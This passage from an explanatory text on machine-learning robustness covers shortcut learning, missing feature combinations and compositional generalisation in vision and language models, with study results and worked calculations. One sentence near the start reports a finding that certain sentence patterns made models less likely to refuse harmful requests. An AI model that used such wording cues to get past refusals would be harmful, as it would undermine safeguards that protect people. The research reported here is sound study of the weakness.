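cross-domain: (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.4) / 0.70 = 47%

This nearly matches the gap for OLMo 2, although here the only cause is that one template is harder to understand. The published results therefore show that these models are sensitive to wording, but are weak evidence that the models connect particular patterns with particular subjects. A stronger test would choose the pairs from the training data before looking at any answers, which would be possible for OLMo 2 because the researchers know it was trained on FlanV2.

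Shaib and colleagues also found that adding certain sentence patterns made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What is rare when any request is allowed?

The pet-photo program had two animals and two settings, so a developer could list the four groups and count the photos in each, but no such list exists for a general-purpose language model. People may ask it for a poem, a diagnosis or a piece of code in almost any wording, so few inputs fall outside its intended range. To be "in-domain", a request must also have parts that each appear in the training data, and outsiders can't check this if the developer hasn't published the data.

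Language models train on so much text that it is hard to guess whether a combination is rare. OLMo 2 was trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a combination that occurs once in every billion tokens would appear about 3,000 times. It may still be rare relative to the usual combination, as blond men were in CelebA, because the usual combination could be a thousand times more common.

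Even a short list of cues produces too many groups. UNMASK found ten patterns, each of which can be present or absent, so combining them with the three inference labels gives 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible groups. If the 206,175 training examples that Sagawa and colleagues used were spread evenly, each group would have about 67, but in practice many groups would be empty. Many requests to a language model also have no single correct answer, so "label" would have to mean something looser, such as whether the response does what the person asked.

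A developer also can't define a group as the questions the model got wrong. Every model that makes errors has an accuracy of zero on that group, so its worst-group accuracy would be meaningless. Someone has to define the groups by features of the request before seeing the answers. Shaib and colleagues used correct answers to define "in-domain", which has a similar flaw because a failure on the original wording can then never count as in-domain.

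Paired requests avoid much of the difficulty. A tester writes two versions of a request that should get the same answer but differ in one suspected cue, such as a negation word or the order of clauses. If the answer gets worse with one version, the model is sensitive to something it should ignore, whatever its training data contained. UNMASK's rewrites use this principle. A looser version, comparing pictures with and without a cue, works for vision-language models. Both versions have to be requests someone might plausibly make. A model that replies "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" hasn't given a wrong answer, because the question has no right one.

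A developer needs a sample of real requests to measure how often a fault affects people, because the tester chooses the cue in paired requests. Such a sample is easier to get when a company uses a general model for one job. If the job is sorting customer complaints, the company knows the labels and has past complaints on file, so it can count how often each suspected cue appears with each label and write extra test cases for the rare pairs.

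## Familiar parts in combinations withheld from training

In a small artificial dataset, researchers can list every possible combination of features, which nobody can do for requests to a general-purpose language model. They render every combination of, for example, shape and colour, remove some from training and test a model only on those. Every shape and every colour stays in the training data, so the test pictures are in-domain, but their combinations are missing from training rather than rare. The ability to handle these combinations is called *compositional generalisation*.

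### Ten objects in ten settings

Suppose a dataset has ten objects and ten settings, which make 100 possible combinations. A developer takes 100 pictures of object 1 in setting 1, 100 of object 2 in setting 2, and so on. Every object and every setting then appears 100 times, but the training set covers only ten of the 100 combinations.

A model trained to name the object could label all 1,000 pictures correctly either by identifying the object itself or by identifying the setting and naming the object that usually appears there. This is a ten-way version of the Waterbirds images in which the background matches every bird. Identifying the object would also give the right answer on all 90 missing combinations, while relying on the setting would give the wrong answer every time.

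Ten test pictures are enough to distinguish the rules. They show object 1 in setting 2, object 2 in setting 3, and so on, up to object 10 in setting 1. The setting rule gets all ten wrong. Adding the same pictures to the training set has much less effect, as the table shows.

| Training pictures | Object rule | Setting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on the diagonal | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus one picture of each of ten other combinations | 100% | 99.0% |
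| The same, plus 100 pictures of each of the ten | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, a large network could use the setting and memorise the ten exceptions. In the third row, the setting no longer determines the answer, but 80 combinations are still missing. Whether a network handles those depends on what it has learned, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Missing pairs and missing foursomes

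Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained over 2,000 models to estimate every attribute of a picture. Their most realistic dataset, MPI3D, contains photographs of an object on a robot's finger. Seven attributes vary: the object's colour, shape and size, the background colour, the camera height and the robot's position on two axes.

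About 30% of the pictures were for training and the rest for testing. The researchers divided them in four ways:

- **Random:** training and test pictures come from the same mix.
- **Composition:** every value occurs in training, but some combinations don't.
- **Interpolation:** some values in the middle of an attribute's range are missing.
- **Extrapolation:** the values at the end of the range are missing.

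Only the first two keep the test pictures in-domain. The score for each attribute is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the attribute)

so 100% is perfect, and a model that always answers with the average gets 0%. Scores can be negative. The table gives results on MPI3D for five of the 17 kinds of model.

| Model | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
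| Small convolutional network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| DenseNet | 100.0 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 7.0 |
| PCL, which learns first from unlabelled pairs of pictures | 95.8 | 10.7 | 21.8 | −4.1 |

No model scored above 49.0 on composition. But on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn rooms, both versions of ResNet-50 scored 100.0 on it.

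Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object are nearly always in the same place and most attributes are colours, so a network can identify each colour from a fixed part of the image. ResNet-50 scored only 23.4 on a computer-drawn version of MPI3D, so MPI3D's real photographs don't explain the difference.

The missing combinations also differ in kind, which may matter as much. In MPI3D, the composition test covers only the robot's two axes, with 40 positions each. Every training picture has at least one axis in its first six positions, so all 34 × 34 = 1,156 pairs of later positions are missing, or 72% of the 1,600 possible pairs. In Shapes3D, the test covers four attributes, and every training picture has the first value of at least one of them. All pairs and triples of values therefore still occur in training, and only combinations of four are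 missing.

A third dataset, dSprites, falls in between. All pairs occur, but some sets of three are missing, and ResNet-50 scored 81.0 on a version without ambiguous rotations. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so they can't establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that a missing pair is more of a problem than a missing combination of four.

### More combinations with the same number of pictures

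Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, varied how many of the possible combinations a network was trained on. One of their datasets has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions. They withheld six of the 36 combinations, so that each vehicle and each direction was in exactly one withheld combination, and trained networks on increasing shares of the other 30 to identify both the vehicle and the direction.

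The total stayed at 70,000 pictures, so a network trained on 18 combinations had about 3,900 pictures of each, and one trained on all 30 had about 2,300. As the number of combinations rose, accuracy on the withheld ones improved substantially, while accuracy on new pictures of the training combinations fell somewhat. The same happened with computer-drawn cars and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. A developer who compares training sets only by accuracy on new pictures of the training combinations could therefore choose the set with fewer combinations, which produces a network that is worse on new ones.

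Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose even when the researchers started with the viewpoints closest to the withheld ones and added more distant ones. The improvement therefore can't be explained by larger training sets including closer viewpoints. The test combinations stayed the same throughout, so the comparison is fair. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) uses a similar design, reserving 20% of the combinations for testing while shrinking the training set.

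Two separate networks, one for the vehicle and one for the viewpoint, did much better on withheld combinations than one network for both. On familiar combinations, the single network did as well or slightly better. The number of neurons doesn't explain the separate networks' advantage on withheld combinations, because they still did better with an eighth as many.

Madan and colleagues attribute the advantage to specialised neurons, such as one that responds to a particular car seen from any direction. They measure a neuron's specialisation as the geometric mean of its selectivity and its invariance. Selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred car and b is its average for the others. Invariance is 1 minus the range of its activity for the preferred car across viewpoints. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 has a selectivity of 0.6.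 If its activity for the preferred car varies from 0.7 to 0.9, its invariance is 0.8 and its specialisation is √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

Neuron specialisation rose along with accuracy on withheld combinations and was higher in the separate networks. This fits the explanation that specialised neurons caused the improvement, but doesn't prove it.

### What more data can't fix

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) compares the effect of adding more pictures to the training data with the effect of adding more combinations. Each grid has n values for each of two attributes, and each value occurs in k combinations during training. Training on only the diagonal of the ten-by-ten grid corresponds to n = 10 and k = 1.

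With n = 3 and k = 1, a ResNet-50 trained on up to four times as many pictures was still 60–80% less accurate on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. This is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems. When k = 1, each value of one attribute always appears with the same value of the other, so more pictures of the same three combinations can't teach the network which attribute each question is about.

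The case n = 3 and k = 2 is more surprising. Accuracy at recognising digits dropped by about 78% on unseen combinations of digit and colour, although each digit had appeared in two of the three colours. The network may be using the missing combination as a cue. If the digit 4 is never red in training, red is good evidence against a 4, and a network that uses this evidence will get a red 4 wrong. With more values the cue is weaker, since each colour rules out a smaller share of the digits. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy rose with n when only one combination per value was missing.

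Accuracy on unseen combinations also rose as training covered more of the grid. On the largest grids, accuracy was near chance when training covered less than 10% of the combinations, 60–80% when it covered between a quarter and three-quarters, and above 90% on most datasets when it covered more. These figures are biased upward because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose the best version of each network.

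Recent studies of image generators have found similar results. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of pictures. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as more combinations are withheld from training, especially for spatial relations, and that extra data help only a little.

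### When two combinations per value are enough

A network could do much better if it represented a picture as a sum of parts. Suppose its internal vector for a cow on a beach is one vector for the cow plus one for the beach, and likewise for other pairs. Then

cow on a beach = cow on a road − dog on a road + dog on a beach

and all three pictures on the right could be in the training data even if the one on the left isn't.

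The diagonal of the ten-by-ten grid gives only ten such sums, which can't be separated into object and setting. Adding object 1 in setting 2, object 2 in setting 3 and so on gives 20 sums. These link all the objects and settings in one chain, and steps like the one above give the 80 missing combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to classify every unseen combination correctly, provided the features add up exactly and the part vectors are sufficiently independent.

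The combinations also have to be linked. If objects 1 and 2 occur only in settings 1 and 2, objects 3 and 4 only in settings 3 and 4, and so on, each object and each setting still appears in two combinations. But no combination links one group to another, so a classifier could still use the setting to narrow the object down to two.

This result concerns how a network uses features it has already learned. The proof assumes that those features are additive, and two combinations per value were far too few for the networks trained from scratch to develop such features. Their features became strongly additive only when they had seen more than three-quarters of the grid.

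Pretrained models already have some of this structure. With two combinations per value, the best model Uselis and colleagues tested identified at least one attribute in every dataset with over 90% accuracy, but no model identified every attribute. CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. All the pretrained models beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and all improved with more combinations.

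*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that additive features are necessary for compositional generalization, and finds that CLIP and SigLIP models are moving towards them. But additive features don't prevent shortcuts. In Zaazou and Thomas's tests, both kinds of model still did badly on Waterbirds when every training background matched the bird. A classifier can separate the parts only if its training data include pictures that break the usual pairing.

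### Combinations that CLIP never saw

CLIP's training data are too large to design as a grid, but researchers can search them for combinations that never occur. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected ordinary captioned photographs whose objects had all appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. They then tested whether the model ranked the right photograph in its top ten for a caption, and the right caption in its top ten for a photograph.

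CLIP models found photographs about as well for new combinations as for known ones, and did only slightly worse at finding captions. Their success depended on how often each object had appeared on its own. For objects with frequencies f₁ to fₙ, the researchers used the geometric mean:

(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appeared a million times and another 100 times, their geometric mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each appeared 10,000 times. A rare object therefore greatly lowers the prediction, however common the other object is.

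This is good evidence that CLIP can handle many combinations it never saw, but a model could pass the test without recognising every object. For example, it could find the right photograph of a giraffe and a bicycle by recognising only the giraffe. A photograph of eight objects could also count as a new combination even if every pair of them appeared together in training, as long as all eight never did. This may be why 89–98% of the photographs in the caption test counted as new combinations. The search also counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it, so it could miss combinations that were visible in the training pictures.

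Another study found that pairings do matter. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how often two words occur together compared with what chance would produce:

PMI = log [p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word))]

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is 10. On generated images of many pairs of concepts, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with CLIP's accuracy, and the accuracy gap between images in the top 5% and bottom 5% of values was 14%.

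The two findings are compatible. The high correlation shows that accuracy closely follows the pairing, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, and with a gap of 14% CLIP can still recognise many objects in unusual combinations. Naming an object is also harder than finding a photograph by any of its contents. A developer who wants to predict CLIP's errors should probably count both single objects and pairs.

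### Small objects in the corner

Size and position are easy to overlook when listing what a system accepts. In ImageNet, the main object is usually near the centre and fills about half of the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested the effect of changing both. They cut out the box around each object, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the box at one of three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. They put some objects on their original background and others on the background of a random picture.

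The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which got 85.9% of the original pictures right.

| Share of the picture covered by the box | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| 14% | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

Testing one change at a time would underestimate the effect of combining changes. With the object in the centre, shrinking it from the largest size to the smallest lowered the score by 20.2 points on its own background, and switching to a random background lowered it by 12.4 points at the largest size. If these losses were additive, the score for the smallest object on a random background would be 47.2%, but it was 20.2%.

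Some of this loss has causes other than shortcuts. A small object has less detail, the random picture may contain other objects that a model could reasonably name, and the pasted boxes have visible edges. But changing the background doesn't remove detail from the object, so the extra loss on random backgrounds suggests that the model relies more on the background when the object is small.

Standard training improvements didn't solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered copies of its images scored 80.3% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for a plain ResNet-50. But on the largest objects in the corner of a random background, it scored 36.4%, while the plain model scored 46.6%.

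Training on the unusual pictures helped far more. Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of all twelve types of picture, which raised its accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of a random background from 6.8% to 54.5%. Even when only 20% of the fine-tuning pictures came from the eight harder types, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the four hardest from 16.5% to 57.6%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reached 59.8%, while JTT reached only 46.5%. Having some examples of the rare combinations mattered much more here than the choice of correction method.

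### When a specification lists only single values

A supplier could truthfully say that a system accepts any of ten objects in any of ten settings, and that its training data include every object and every setting, even if each object appears in only one setting. To find the 90 missing combinations, a buyer would need the number of training pictures for each pairing of object and setting.

If a combination is missing from the training data, that is a reason to test the system on it, but it doesn't prove that the system will fail. ResNet-50 handled the missing combinations in Shapes3D perfectly, and CLIP often succeeds on combinations absent from its training data. Banning every untrained combination would therefore rule out many uses that work.

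A buyer could easily test a grid of this size by photographing each of the 90 missing combinations once. If the system gets them all right, its average error rate on those combinations is below about 3.3% with 95% confidence, because 0.967⁹⁰ is about 0.05. It could still fail half the time on a particular combination, since it would have an even chance of getting that one picture right.

With ten attributes of five values each, a buyer can test the 1,125 pairs of values instead of every full combination. Each picture contains 45 pairs, so the test needs at least 25 pictures, and in practice somewhat more. It could miss a failure that requires three unusual values at once. It would have caught most of the loss that Fatima and colleagues measured, because performance on a small object against a random background was already down to 20.2% with the object in the centre of the picture, and moving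 it to the corner lowered performance by only another five points.
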